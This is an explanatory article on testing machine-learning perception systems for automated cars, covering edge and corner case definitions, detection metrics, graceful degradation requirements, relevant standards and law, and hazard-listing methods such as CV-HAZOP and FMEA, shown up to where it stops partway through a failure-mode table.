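# Testing machine-learning perception systems at their limits: edge cases, failure modes and graceful degradation

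## Perception systems, edge cases and the example used throughout

A perception system is a set of sensors and models that turns raw sensor data into detections, labels or maps for a person or another program to use. In a car, it locates pedestrians and other vehicles; in a hospital, it may mark a suspicious region on a scan. Most such systems now use machine learning. A training procedure fits the rule for recognising a pedestrian, for example, to a large collection of labelled images, instead of a programmer writing the rule by hand.

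Systems built this way tend to work well in conditions that are common in their training images and less predictably in others. Testing at the limits is meant to find where performance becomes less predictable and what goes wrong there. It also covers graceful degradation, meaning whether the loss of performance stays within stated limits, is noticed in time and leads to a safe outcome.

### From an image to a list of boxes

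A camera image reaches the model as a grid of numbers. A colour frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, usually between 0 and 255, so about 6.2 million numbers in all. The detector, a neural network, processes this grid through many layers of arithmetic. The early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and the later ones to larger patterns. For each of many candidate positions, the network outputs four numbers that define a rectangle, called the bounding box, and a score for each class it was trained to recognise, such as pedestrian, cyclist or car. Software then discards the candidates whose best score falls below a threshold, say 0.5, and removes near-duplicates. This leaves a short list of detections, each with a bounding box and a label such as "pedestrian, 0.91", where 0.91 is the confidence score. Detections with a score of 0.9 are not necessarily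 right nine times in ten, even though the score looks like a probability.

Suppose a set of test images contains 10 pedestrians and the detector draws 9 boxes, 8 on pedestrians and 1 on a lamp post. Recall is the share of the real pedestrians that the detector found, here 8 out of 10, or 0.80. Precision is the share of its boxes that are right, here 8 out of 9, or 0.89. A box counts as being on a pedestrian if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is high enough, commonly at least 0.5. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. If both boxes are 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the drawn one sits 10 pixels too far to the left, they share 3,000 of the 5,000 pixels they cover, so the IoU is 0.6 and the box counts. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, which is traced by lowering the confidence threshold.

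These numbers would be the same whether the two missed pedestrians were 80 m away or directly in front of the bumper.

### An answer for every input

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, defines a model in its machine-learning guidance as a parameterised function that maps inputs to outputs. The model will therefore produce a result for any input grid of the right size, whether it shows a street, a mud-covered lens or random noise. Bolte, Bär and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving*, used semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. Their network had 19 classes and gave each pixel the class with the highest score. It had no "none of these" option, so an object of an unknown kind still received a familiar label.

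A detector has slightly more freedom, since it can return no boxes. But an empty list amounts to reporting that there is no pedestrian, and it looks the same whether the road is clear or fog has hidden someone. Conventional software often stops with an error when it meets data it cannot process, but a detector can run through a million frames without crashing and still give wrong answers. To check its answers, a tester has to compare them with ground truth, a separate record of what was really there. The confidence score is a poor substitute because neural networks tend to be overconfident, especially on unfamiliar input.

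A perception system may miss a pedestrian because a part has broken, for example when a cable has come loose or some of the camera's pixels have died. EASA reserves the word "failure" for this kind of event, after which a component can no longer function as intended. The system may also miss a pedestrian when every part works as designed, because the design is inadequate for the situation. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman recalls an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. The cause, which no hardware diagnostic would have found, was apparently that its training data contained neither rain nor construction zones.

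Car makers have a separate standard for the second problem, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". *Introducing Edge Cases* (Kalisvaart, 2021) describes the 2019 version as concerning hazards that result from functional insufficiencies. The standard's term for a circumstance that exposes such an insufficiency is "triggering condition". A second camera protects against the failure of the first, but it does little to prevent a mistake about a yellow raincoat if both cameras feed models with the same training.

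### What counts as an edge case

Engineers broadly agree that rare and difficult situations deserve separate tests, but they disagree about what to call them. The literature covered by *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) often uses "edge case" and "corner case" as synonyms. ARCADE (2021), a European coordination project, concluded from a workshop that the terminology needed more work because an industry specification and a United Nations working group were using different definitions.

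Some definitions of an edge case are based on rarity. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024), in *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, quote an earlier formulation by Koopman and others, in which an edge case is a rare situation that "still needs specific design attention". An event that is rare for one car can be frequent across a fleet. If 10,000 cars each drive 40 km a day, an event that occurs once in a million kilometres happens every two or three days. The definition sets no threshold for rarity, and Rahmani and colleagues doubt that a universal one is possible, because it would depend on the system, the conditions in which it is permitted to operate and the organisation's safety goals.

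Rahmani and colleagues report that *A Systematic Approach Towards the Definition of the Terms Edge Case* (Vater, Sonntag and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes edge cases from corner cases by the number of parameters involved. An edge case has one parameter at an extreme, such as exceptionally low visibility. A corner case combines conditions that are each normal, such as moderate rain on a curve in dense traffic with sudden braking ahead.

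Standards bodies agree that a corner case involves several parameters but disagree about whether each value must be rare. EASA requires every value to be rare, and BSI's *Edge case* (2022), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, likewise contrasts the edge case with a combination of rare but plausible values. In DIN SAE SPEC 91381, as reproduced in Connected Automated Driving's *Padlet Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (2021), each value lies within the system's capabilities and only the combination is rare. A pedestrian in a dark coat in light rain at dusk can therefore be a corner case under the DIN SAE wording but not under EASA's, and a tester who works from EASA's definition alone has no reason to try that combination. For planning tests, it is safer to define a corner case more broadly, as a situation made difficult by a combination of conditions, each of which may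 be ordinary alone.

Parameter definitions cover only the parameters that somebody has listed, and most lists omit clothing colour. These definitions can also leave out difficulty. BSI's first version, of January 2020, required that the conditions challenge the system's capabilities. BSI had dropped that requirement by June 2020, so a rare value now qualifies even if the system handles it easily.

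Bolte and colleagues instead defined a corner case by what happens in front of the car, as a "non-predictable relevant object/class in a relevant location". All three conditions have to hold. An aircraft that enters the picture is unpredictable but irrelevant to driving, and a pedestrian who behaves erratically far from the car's path is not in a relevant location. They also turned the definition into a detection method. One network predicts the next video frame from the previous ones, and subtracting the real frame gives an error for each pixel. A second network segments the image to show whether the error belongs to a movable object, such as a person, rider or car, and where that object is. The output is a score between 0 and 1.

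This catches surprises, but many perception errors involve none. A pedestrian standing still at the kerb in fog is predictable from one frame to the next, yet a detector may miss her in every frame. Another limitation is that the movable classes do not include cargo that has fallen off a lorry.

*Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) keeps Bolte's definition and sorts the cases into five levels, ordered by how hard each should in theory be to detect.

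| Level | What is unusual | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Values in part or all of the image | Dead pixels; a leaf on the windscreen; glare from a setting sun |
| Domain | The general appearance of the surroundings | Heavy snow; traffic on the left after a trip through the Channel Tunnel |
| Object | A single thing | A bear in a residential street; a person with a wheeled walker |
| Scene | The place or number of familiar things | A fallen tree on the road; a demonstration; a traffic jam |
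| Scenario | A pattern over several images | A person who steps out from behind a parked trailer |

The list is useful for generating ideas, but it covers only cameras, not radar or lidar (laser ranging). Its levels are not ordered by danger. Glare, on the lowest level, can hide a pedestrian completely, while the scenario level includes an open railway crossing that the car may safely drive over. The pixel level also mixes hardware defects, such as dead pixels, with conditions that affect a working camera, such as facing the setting sun.

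Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, have a more basic objection. Lists of examples reflect what people find difficult and ignore what the model has trained on. Such lists treat a traffic jam as an anomaly, they point out, yet the systems from BMW and Daimler that let the driver look away operate only in traffic jams. Their alternative is to call an image x with its correct label y a corner case when

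P(x, y) ≈ 0,

where P is the distribution of the training data. In other words, the training set has almost nothing like it. A *semantic* corner case is a new kind of object in an otherwise familiar picture. In a *covariate* corner case the objects are familiar and the picture as a whole is not, as in snow. It follows that training on snow ends its status as a corner case, and that two identical cars with different training sets have different corner cases. Koopman now argues along similar lines: what counts is under-representation in the training data, however common the thing may be on the street. He includes new combinations of familiar items, such as a stop sign on a pole that a construction worker is holding.

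Schmidt and colleagues tested the idea with models trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes without bad weather. They scored each new image by how far its internal representation lay from those of the training images, and measured how well the score separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Separation was over 99% on a collection of real fog, rain, snow and night images. It was lower for artificial fog, at 68% for the lightest of three densities, 87% for the middle one and 98.5% for the heaviest. Over the same densities, one model's segmentation quality, measured by mean IoU, fell from 75.8% to 73.6% and then 68.5%. They conclude that light fog is hard to recognise as unfamiliar partly because it does little harm. The results are consistent with this, but they cover only three densities, and mean IoU is calculated from pixel counts, so a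 model can miss a distant pedestrian, who covers few pixels, without changing the average much.

The formula does not account for time or risk. A child who runs out between parked cars is not a corner case by this definition if the street resembles thousands in the training set. Schmidt and colleagues leave temporal context to future work and do not specify how close to zero is close enough. Koopman holds that any mistake without an equipment defect shows, by definition, that the vehicle met an edge case. This definition is too strong to be useful to testers, because they would learn of an edge case only from the error. Models also make mistakes on well-covered material, for instance where the labels were wrong. Testers can directly set a parameter such as visibility but not a density, so it makes sense to plan tests by parameters and use the training data to look for what the parameters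 miss.

### The running example

The example that recurs from here on is a supervised automated car: it steers and brakes by itself while a human driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. All its figures are invented. It drives at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s. From the moment when a pedestrian becomes detectable, the system needs 0.5 s of processing before the brakes act, and then slows at 5 m/s². The stopping distance is

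13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / (2 × 5) ≈ 6.9 + 19.3 ≈ 26 m.

The car must therefore detect a pedestrian at 30 m. At this speed, it covers the reserve of just under 4 m in a little over a quarter of a second, so a detector that finds the pedestrian half a second late uses up more than the reserve, even if the detection still counts as a success in the recall for the whole video.

The car also has an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which it is meant to work. EASA describes an ODD as a set of operating parameters with their ranges and distribution. It allows one parameter's range to depend on another's value, so the permitted speed could be lower at night. In the example, the ODD requires visibility of at least 100 m.

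### Three boundaries

Talk of testing "at the boundary" can refer to three different things, and the example helps to keep them apart.

People set the limit of the ODD. For the car, that limit is 100 m of visibility, regardless of how well the detector performs. Changing it requires a decision and a new document.

The model's decision boundary is the set of possible images where two classes score equally or where a score crosses the threshold. On one side the output is "pedestrian" and on the other it is not. Every round of training shifts this boundary, and its position cannot be inferred from external conditions such as the weather. An image close to the boundary is not necessarily dangerous. If the model scores an object almost equally as a van and a lorry, the car brakes for it in either case. A confident error occurs when an image lies far from the boundary on the wrong side.

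Another limit is the point at which the system begins to mishandle valid inputs, such as the visibility below which the detector no longer finds pedestrians at 30 m reliably enough. To locate this point, testers need ground truth and a reliability requirement as well as the model. The point may also depend on other conditions, such as whether the pedestrian is wearing a light or dark coat.

If mishandling starts at 60 m, the car has a reserve of 40 m beyond the edge of its ODD. If it starts at 130 m, the car is unsafe in fog that its design documents permit, and a test at exactly 100 m would reveal the problem but not where it starts. The design documents give the ODD limit, but the point where mishandling starts has to be found by measurement or by a deliberate search for inputs close to it.

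## What a system must do to degrade gracefully

"Graceful" is too vague a word to test against, but two groups of researchers have given it more definite meanings. Safety engineers ask what a vehicle can still do after a part has broken, while machine-learning researchers ask how much accuracy a model loses on data unlike its training set. A perception system has to degrade gracefully in both senses.

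### Five responses to a fault

Engineers use terms such as "fail-operational" and "fail-safe" for a system's behaviour after a fault, but they use them inconsistently. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found that some publications reserve "fail-operational" for a system that carries on in full. Others apply it to a system that keeps a core function running just long enough to reach a safe state. The taxonomy replaces these usages with four questions, which an engineer answers in order:

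1. Does the system contain a fault?
2. Can it maintain a safe state, meaning one in which it poses no unreasonable risk?
3. Does it still provide its specified function?
4. Does its available performance, p_a, reach the nominal performance, p_nom, expected of a fault-free system?

The second and third answers together determine the operability o(f) for a combination of faults f. It is 1 if the system is safe and still provides its function, 0 if it is safe but no longer does, and −1 if it is unsafe. The table applies the resulting five terms to an imaginary car with two forward cameras.

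| Term | Definition | Perception example |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | No fault; o = 1 and p_a ≥ p_nom | Both cameras work and the detector finds pedestrians as specified |
| Fail-operational | Fault; o = 1 and p_a ≥ p_nom | One camera dies and the other meets the full specification alone |
| Fail-degraded | Fault; o = 1 and p_a < p_nom | The remaining camera finds pedestrians only at shorter range, and the car slows to match |
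| Fail-safe | Fault; o = 0 | Both cameras die, the function switches off with a warning, and the watching driver takes over |
| Fail-unsafe | Fault; o = −1 | A camera freezes on a picture of an empty road and the car drives on |

Each term describes a system's response to a particular combination of faults. Calling a camera system "fail-operational" without naming the faults is therefore incomplete, and a single combination that nobody considered can make the claim false. A system with 20 possible faults has 2²⁰ − 1 combinations of one or more, which is over a million. Car engineers often assume that only one fault occurs at a time, which reduces the list to 20 but leaves the other combinations uncovered.

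### Safe vehicles with failed parts, and the reverse

The answer also depends on where the engineer draws the system's boundary. Stolte and colleagues describe electronic steering with two motors, A and B. When motor A develops a fault, a protective mechanism stops it from producing torque, so motor A is fail-safe. If motor B can supply all the torque the car needs, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If motor B supplies less, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded.

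A vehicle can be safe even if one of its components is fail-unsafe. Safe Halt, an emergency-stop function from a German research project, receives an emergency path and a maximum speed profile from the main driving software during normal operation. If that software can no longer keep the car safe, Safe Halt steers along the stored path to a stop. It uses a separate obstacle detector because the main one may have failed. The main software then has an operability of −1, and the vehicle has an operability of 0. This works only if the switch between the main software and Safe Halt is fail-operational.

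A component can also work as designed and still make the car unsafe. Suppose a detector is designed to stop sending boxes when its input image is corrupt. If the planning software treats the absence of boxes as an empty road, the car drives on towards a pedestrian. Stolte and colleagues left the common term "fail-silent" out of their taxonomy partly because silence carries information when other systems rely on continuous output. A detector should therefore send different messages for "no pedestrian found" and "no valid result", and a tester should check how the rest of the car handles each.

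A vehicle may also be unsafe when nothing has broken. The taxonomy assumes that a fault-free system can always maintain a safe state, because its specification is sufficient and its designers have considered every technological limit. A car that misses a pedestrian in fog with all its parts intact would therefore count as operational. ISO 21448 covers such performance limits, which Stolte and colleagues left to future work. Their definition of a safe state still applies to these limits, so a tester can ask the last three questions about a condition of a given severity instead of a fault. But because fog thickens continuously, unlike the discrete faults in the taxonomy, someone must decide at what visibility normal operation ends and reduced operation begins.

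### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

*Graceful Degradation and Related Fields* (Dymond, 2021) defines graceful degradation for vision models as optimising the drop in performance as the data move further from the training distribution. It separates passive approaches, in which the model handles such data without further input, from active ones, in which the model takes in new information and changes.

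A passive model may report low confidence or fall back on a coarser label. Dymond's example is a drone that surveys a coast after a tsunami. It could flag an unfamiliar area for its operator to catalogue by hand, or report that land is flooded without identifying the type of land. Zero-shot classification, in which the model tries to recognise a kind of object from a description without having seen examples, is also passive. Active approaches range from a small update, after an operator labels some difficult images, to retraining for a new environment or a new task.

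An active approach changes the model under test, so results from one version may not hold for the next. A tester should therefore treat the passive behaviour as part of the release and each retrained model as a new release. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a similar "outer loop", in which engineers collect data on novel objects, retrain the perception system, and adapt the control system to those objects.

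In systems engineering, Dymond notes, graceful degradation means resilience when parts of a system stop working. This definition concerns the service that remains, whereas the machine-learning definition concerns accuracy on unfamiliar data. A system can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a detector's recall might fall slowly from 0.95 to 0.60 as fog thickens while the car continues at 50 km/h. The car becomes dangerous even though its detector degrades gracefully. In another car, recall might collapse to almost zero in the same fog, but the service would still degrade gracefully if a separate visibility sensor had already slowed the car and warned the driver.

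### Five requirements that a system can fail

Graceful degradation can be tested as five requirements: bounded loss, no unexpected drop inside the ODD, recognition of the degraded state, a timely and safe response, and justified recovery. Each needs its own test because a system can meet any four and fail the fifth.

Bounded loss means that performance stays at or above a stated floor at every severity for which the system offers a service. McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, explain why a floor matters more than a gentle slope. If a handwriting classifier for sorting post makes errors on more than 5% of items, the mistakes may cost more than the labour it saves, and it makes little difference how far beyond 5% it goes. Their measure counts performance below a threshold τ as zero:

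EVP = ∫ a(δ) dδ, from δ = 0 to D,

where a(δ) is the accuracy under a disturbance of size δ, and D is the smallest size at which accuracy falls below τ. They tested image classifiers on disturbances computed to mislead them, with τ at 70%. Models trained against large disturbances scored worse than models trained against a moderate one, because they gained accuracy below the threshold and lost it above.

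As an acceptance criterion, though, the area under the accuracy-severity curve can hide a complete failure at high severity. A model with an accuracy of 0.95 up to severity 4 and zero beyond it scores 3.8, and so does one with an accuracy of 0.76 up to severity 5. If the system has to work up to severity 5, only the second model is acceptable. Requiring a minimum accuracy at each severity would rule out the first.

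A car can meet every other requirement and still fail on bounded loss. In fog with 80 m of visibility, such a car recognises the condition, slows promptly to 30 km/h and speeds up again only when the fog has gone. Its recall also declines smoothly. But it finds only 55 of every 100 pedestrians, and the engineers who judged 30 km/h to be safe had assumed it would find at least 70.

A performance floor for fog does not cover low sun, so the ODD needs its own requirement that performance should not fall sharply under any permitted condition or combination of conditions. Suppose recall is 0.95 in most permitted conditions but 0.50 when the sun is just above the horizon, as it is in 5% of the test images. Overall recall is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.50 ≈ 0.93, so the drop is barely visible in the average. Even if the car recognises every such moment, slows in time and recovers properly, it fails this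 requirement, because its ODD includes normal service in low sun. The National Academies conclude that machine-learning components need verified accuracy throughout the operating domain, and that current ones fall short, partly because they give too little weight to rare events.

A car that responds correctly to low visibility may still fail to recognize it. Testers may trigger the low-visibility alarm by hand 100 times and see the car slow correctly every time. But if the car estimates visibility on the road at 130 m when it is really 85 m, the alarm won't sound and the car will stay at 50 km/h, although its recall is still above the floor for fog. The function that checks whether the car is inside its ODD often depends on machine learning too, and the National Academies point out that its errors can threaten safety. If the visibility estimate can be wrong by 10 m in either direction, the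 car has to slow at a reading of 110 m to be sure of slowing when true visibility is 100 m. It will then sometimes slow when visibility is really 120 m. Testing cannot remove all uncertainty, because nobody can check before deployment whether the test examples represent the unfamiliar conditions the car will meet.

The response must be timely and safe. A car that recognises fog within half a second and then stops in a live lane just after a bend has met the other requirements, but a lorry coming round the bend could hit it. According to Stolte and colleagues, ISO/TR 4804, a technical report on automated driving, distinguishes a safe state from a "minimal risk condition", which a vehicle enters when it cannot complete its trip. They conclude that a minimal risk condition may still exceed the accepted level of risk.

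A car can also respond to uncertainty by slowing down instead of stopping. If it cannot identify an object 100 m ahead, the National Academies suggest that it slow down and move closer, which may allow the vision system to recognise the object. But at a gentle 2 m/s², a car needs 2.8 s and about 31 m to slow from 50 to 30 km/h. It would reach a pedestrian who was 30 m ahead when braking began before it had slowed to 30 km/h, unless it detected her and braked harder.

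Finally, the system needs good evidence before it returns to normal operation. On a road with patches of fog, a car might recognise one patch and slow in time, then accelerate after a single clear second and meet the next patch at 50 km/h. Each slowdown may pass its own test, yet the car keeps leaving its safe mode on too little evidence. Some authors whom Stolte and colleagues review hold that a fail-safe system should leave its safe state only after an additional measure, such as an external reset. This is reasonable for a dead camera, which will not repair itself, but too strict for fog, which clears. A requirement for fog can instead set a higher visibility threshold for returning to normal operation than for leaving it, and specify how long the improvement must last.

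### The requirement for the example car

The makers of the car in the running example add a reduced mode below its ODD limit of 100 m, with these invented thresholds:

| Visibility | Minimum recall at 30 m | What the car does | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m or more | 0.90 | Drives at up to 50 km/h | About 26 m |
| Below 100 m, down to 75 m | 0.70 | Slows to 30 km/h | About 11 m |
| Below 75 m | None | Warns the driver and withdraws | Depends on the driver |

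At 30 km/h, or 8.3 m/s, the car stops in

8.3 × 0.5 + 8.3² / (2 × 5) ≈ 4.2 + 6.9 ≈ 11 m.

The lower speed may make a recall of 0.70 at 30 m acceptable. At that speed, a car that misses a pedestrian at 30 m has another 19 m, or about 2.3 s, to detect her and still stop, compared with less than 4 m at 50 km/h. If three detection attempts in that stretch, starting at 30 m, were independent and each had a recall of 0.70, all three would miss her in 0.3³ = 2.7% of cases. The attempts are not independent, because a dark coat that hides her at 30 m may still hide her at 20 m. The makers therefore also have to measure how many of the pedestrians missed at 30 m the detector finds before the car is 11 m away.

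Recall counts only at the confidence threshold set for the release, with the usual minimum IoU of 0.5. Otherwise, the makers could raise recall in fog by lowering the threshold for the test until the system labelled lamp posts as pedestrians. A separate limit on false boxes prevents them from releasing the system with such a low threshold.

The table gives the bounded loss and the intended response. For the ODD requirement, the makers must also show that when visibility is above 100 m, recall stays at 0.90 in the permitted combinations that matter, such as dark coats in low sun, as well as on average. The car must detect when visibility crosses 100 m and 75 m, and it may return to 50 km/h only after visibility has stayed above 100 m. The time allowed for each step depends on how suddenly fog can appear on the roads where the car operates.

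### Standards and European law

The standard most directly relevant to the example car is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It extends ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448 to AI components. It includes guidance on metrics and thresholds, on limiting insufficient outputs, and on safety measures during operation. It does not prescribe detailed product characteristics, on the grounds that applications vary too widely and the technology changes too fast. Instead, it focuses on how a manufacturer can build an assurance argument for a particular project, which is a reasoned case, supported by evidence, that the AI component is safe enough. So the makers of the example car would have to justify their figure of 0.70 themselves.

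ISO/PAS 8800 is a "publicly available specification". Its first edition, from December 2024, is still the published edition, but ISO has listed it as "to be revised" since 10 February 2026.

UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, also relies on a safety case. According to the National Academies, a developer documents design decisions, risk assessments, testing procedures and mitigation strategies, and supports each safety claim with evidence and reasoning. For example, "the car recognises visibility below 100 m in time" would be one claim, and the fog test results would be part of the evidence for it.

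Article 15 is the main provision on robustness in the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*). It requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. One way to achieve this is redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but the article sets no figures and does not expressly require them to report accuracy under each condition.

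The Act's explanatory text comes closer to defining degraded operation. *Recital 75*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, mentions mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when certain anomalies occur or when it is outside predetermined boundaries. The 75 m limit in the example is such a boundary. In the recital, these mechanisms are only an example of a technical solution.

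Article 15 does not apply yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days before that date, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU product laws in Annex I.

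Even then, the article will not bind the example car directly. The EU's approval rules for motor vehicles are listed in Section B of Annex I, and only a few other articles of the Act apply to high-risk systems in Section B products. Any equivalent duty for cars would have to come through vehicle law. The 2026 regulation moved machinery to the same section and instructed the Commission to write corresponding requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

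Medical devices are in Section A, so Article 15 can apply directly to a high-risk system that marks suspicious regions on scans. The Commission may limit its requirements where medical-device law already gives equivalent protection. A design on the market before 2 August 2028 is exempt until its maker changes it significantly. If its intended users are public authorities, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

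## Listing the ways a vision system can fail before testing it

The requirements table for the example car has thresholds for visibility but none for low sun, mud on the lens or a reflection in a shop window. The car's makers need a failure catalogue before they plan any tests, which lists each failure mode with its condition, the detector's error and the consequence. They can build most of it at a desk. Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) works forward from conditions to errors, while failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the errors. ISO 21448 also sorts scenarios by whether the makers know about them and whether they are hazardous.

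### Guide words for cameras

HAZOP comes from the chemical industry of the early 1970s. People from several disciplines go through a system together and combine an item, one of its parameters and a "guide word" that describes a deviation. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) gives the example of a valve (the item) with too much (the guide word) flow (the parameter). The group then works out what the deviation would cause.

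In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues adapted the method to computer vision. They modelled vision as a flow of information. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air or fog, and bounces off one or more objects until some of it enters the observer (the camera). The camera turns the light into numbers, and an algorithm extracts the result from them. Information can get lost at every stage. They call any circumstance that causes such a loss a hazard, and record it at the stage where it first occurs.

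The model has seven "locations" because the group divided the camera into optics and electronics and treated interactions between several objects separately. The table shows one combination for each of six locations. The seventh, the algorithm, covers losses during processing, such as rounding errors.

| Location | Parameter and guide word | Meaning | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light sources | Intensity, more | A light is stronger than expected | Overexposed objects |
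| Medium | Transparency, less | Fog or haze | Distant objects fade |
| Object | Texture, no | A surface is completely plain | No reliable match between two camera images |
| Objects | Reflectance, close | A reflecting object is nearer than expected | The software takes a mirrored scene for a real one |
| Camera optics | Aperture, where else | Reflections between lenses project the aperture's outline | The software takes the outline for an object |
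| Camera electronics | Exposure, less | The exposure time is too short | Dark areas lose detail |

Seven of the 17 guide words are standard in any HAZOP, including "no", "more" and "part of". The others, such as "behind" and "faster", cover space and time. Applying all 17 to each of the 52 parameters gives 884 combinations. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that nine computer-vision experts spent a year on the analysis. Several people worked through each location, wrote down what every combination could mean and what would follow from it, then compared results. Because a combination can have several meanings and a meaning can have several consequences, they ended up with 947 unique and meaningful entries.

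The full published *CV-HAZOP Checklist* has 1,470 entries, according to Zendel's *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (2023). This count overstates the number of separate hazards, because many rows only refer to other rows ("See Less") and a few contain just the word "MISSING".

### From a guide word to a test image

The checklist covers low sun under the location "light sources", the parameter "position" and the guide word "in front of". One meaning of this combination is that the light source is part of the scene in front of the camera and may appear directly in the image. This can cause overexposure of parts of the image, reflections from the optics, false rays, and blooming, in which a very bright spot spills over into neighbouring pixels. With the guide word "behind", the sun is behind the camera, shadows are short and smooth surfaces show little contrast. A test with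 the sun behind the car is therefore not a neutral comparison for one with the sun ahead.

None of these rows mentions a pedestrian, so someone has to turn them into instructions for a test image. In *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017) point out that analysts may interpret the same generic entry very differently. They propose rewriting the list for each task. The experts decide whether each entry is relevant, agree on a precise description of what the image must contain, and delete duplicates. For the example car, the description might be: "The sun is in the picture, at most 10° above the horizon, and its glare overlaps a pedestrian 30 m away." Testers could film this in a situation that Breitenstein and colleagues describe, where the car turns into a street that leads west at sunset.

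The description refers to glare because the sun itself is rarely behind a pedestrian 30 m away. From a camera 1.3 m above a level road, the head of a 1.7 m tall pedestrian at that distance reaches only about 0.8° above the horizontal. The sun crosses that 0.8° in a few minutes, but its glare can hide the pedestrian for much longer.

The affected area also has to be large enough to matter, and the 2017 study suggests a minimum of 1/64 of the image. In a frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels, that is 32,400 pixels. Suppose that, with the car's lens, an object's height in pixels is 1,000 times its real height divided by its distance. The pedestrian is then 57 pixels high and perhaps 20 wide, or about 1,100 pixels. A patch of glare far smaller than the minimum could cover her completely, so the makers should compare the size of the glare with the pedestrian instead of the whole image.

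### Evidence that listed hazards cause errors

To check their list, Zendel and colleagues used stereo vision, in which software estimates distance by matching points between two camera images. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant to this task, looked for examples in three public datasets and outlined the affected areas. The group then compared the errors of six algorithms inside and outside those areas. The share of wrong pixels inside the outlines was 1.05 to 2.23 times the share in the whole image, depending on the dataset and the algorithm. Boxes of the same size in random places had about the same error as the whole image, so the size of the areas does not explain the difference. All six algorithms followed hand-written matching rules, so the ratios may differ for a trained detector.

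The results were most erratic on KITTI, the only one of the three datasets with street scenes. Its ground truth comes from a laser scanner, which also has trouble with reflections and with transparent or very dark surfaces. Ground truth was available for 46% of all pixels but only 37% of those inside the outlines. A low-sun test has a similar problem if an annotator has to mark a pedestrian hidden by glare, so the testers should record the pedestrian's position by other means.

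The 2017 study reduced the list to 117 entries for stereo vision and looked for them in the Middlebury, KITTI, Sintel, Freiburg and HCI datasets. It found examples of 48 entries, but 50 did not appear in any dataset. For the rest, the examples were too small, lacked ground truth or led to disagreement among the experts. The missing hazards included a cracked lens, dried mud on one lens and a cloud of pollen or small leaves. The study classifies these three as negative tests, in which the software should fail in a defined way, for example by marking part of its output as invalid. The makers of the example car should record for each entry whether the right output is a box or the message "no valid result".

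### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), the first full edition of ISO 21448, covers functional insufficiencies in performance, such as a detector that misses people in yellow coats, and in specification, such as a missing requirement to detect people lying on the road. It has a separate clause on identifying these insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver looking at a phone instead of supervising the car.

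A catalogue needs separate fields for the model's error and its consequence, because an error does not always lead to hazardous behaviour. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes a chain in which a triggering condition exposes an insufficiency, the insufficiency leads to unintended behaviour, and the vehicle's response determines whether the test passes. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) points out that tracking, sensor fusion and motion planning lie between the detector and any hazardous behaviour. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one frame, for example, a tracker may carry her last position forward and the car may still brake.

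ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a pedestrian in daylight, whom the car detects in time | Area 2: low sun, once the makers have found that it hides pedestrians |
| Unknown | Area 4: an unfamiliar street lamp that causes no error | Area 3: yellow coats, before anyone had noticed the problem |

In area 2, tests measure how the car behaves in each known hazardous scenario. If the risk is too high, the makers change the design or restrict the function, for instance by excluding low sun from the ODD, and test again. The scenario moves to area 1 when the car handles it safely. In area 3, testers search for unknown hazardous scenarios, and each one they find moves to area 2. They can never prove that area 3 is empty, so the makers also have to estimate the remaining risk. Newly discovered harmless scenarios move from area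 4 to area 1. The makers need to retest area 1 after each retraining.

"Known" means known to the people who build and test the system. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a simulation that flags an area 3 scenario whenever a generated layout makes the navigation software violate a safety boundary. That label can only be temporary, because once the scenario is recorded, it is known and belongs in area 2.

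### Six errors a detector can make

An FMEA starts with a system's components, lists the ways in which each can fail, and traces the effects. For a detector, the analysts can apply it to the list of boxes that the rest of the car receives:

| Failure mode | In the output | Possible consequence for the example car |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | No box on a real pedestrian | The car does not brake |
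| False object | A box on a lamp post or a reflection | The car brakes for nothing and the one behind hits it |
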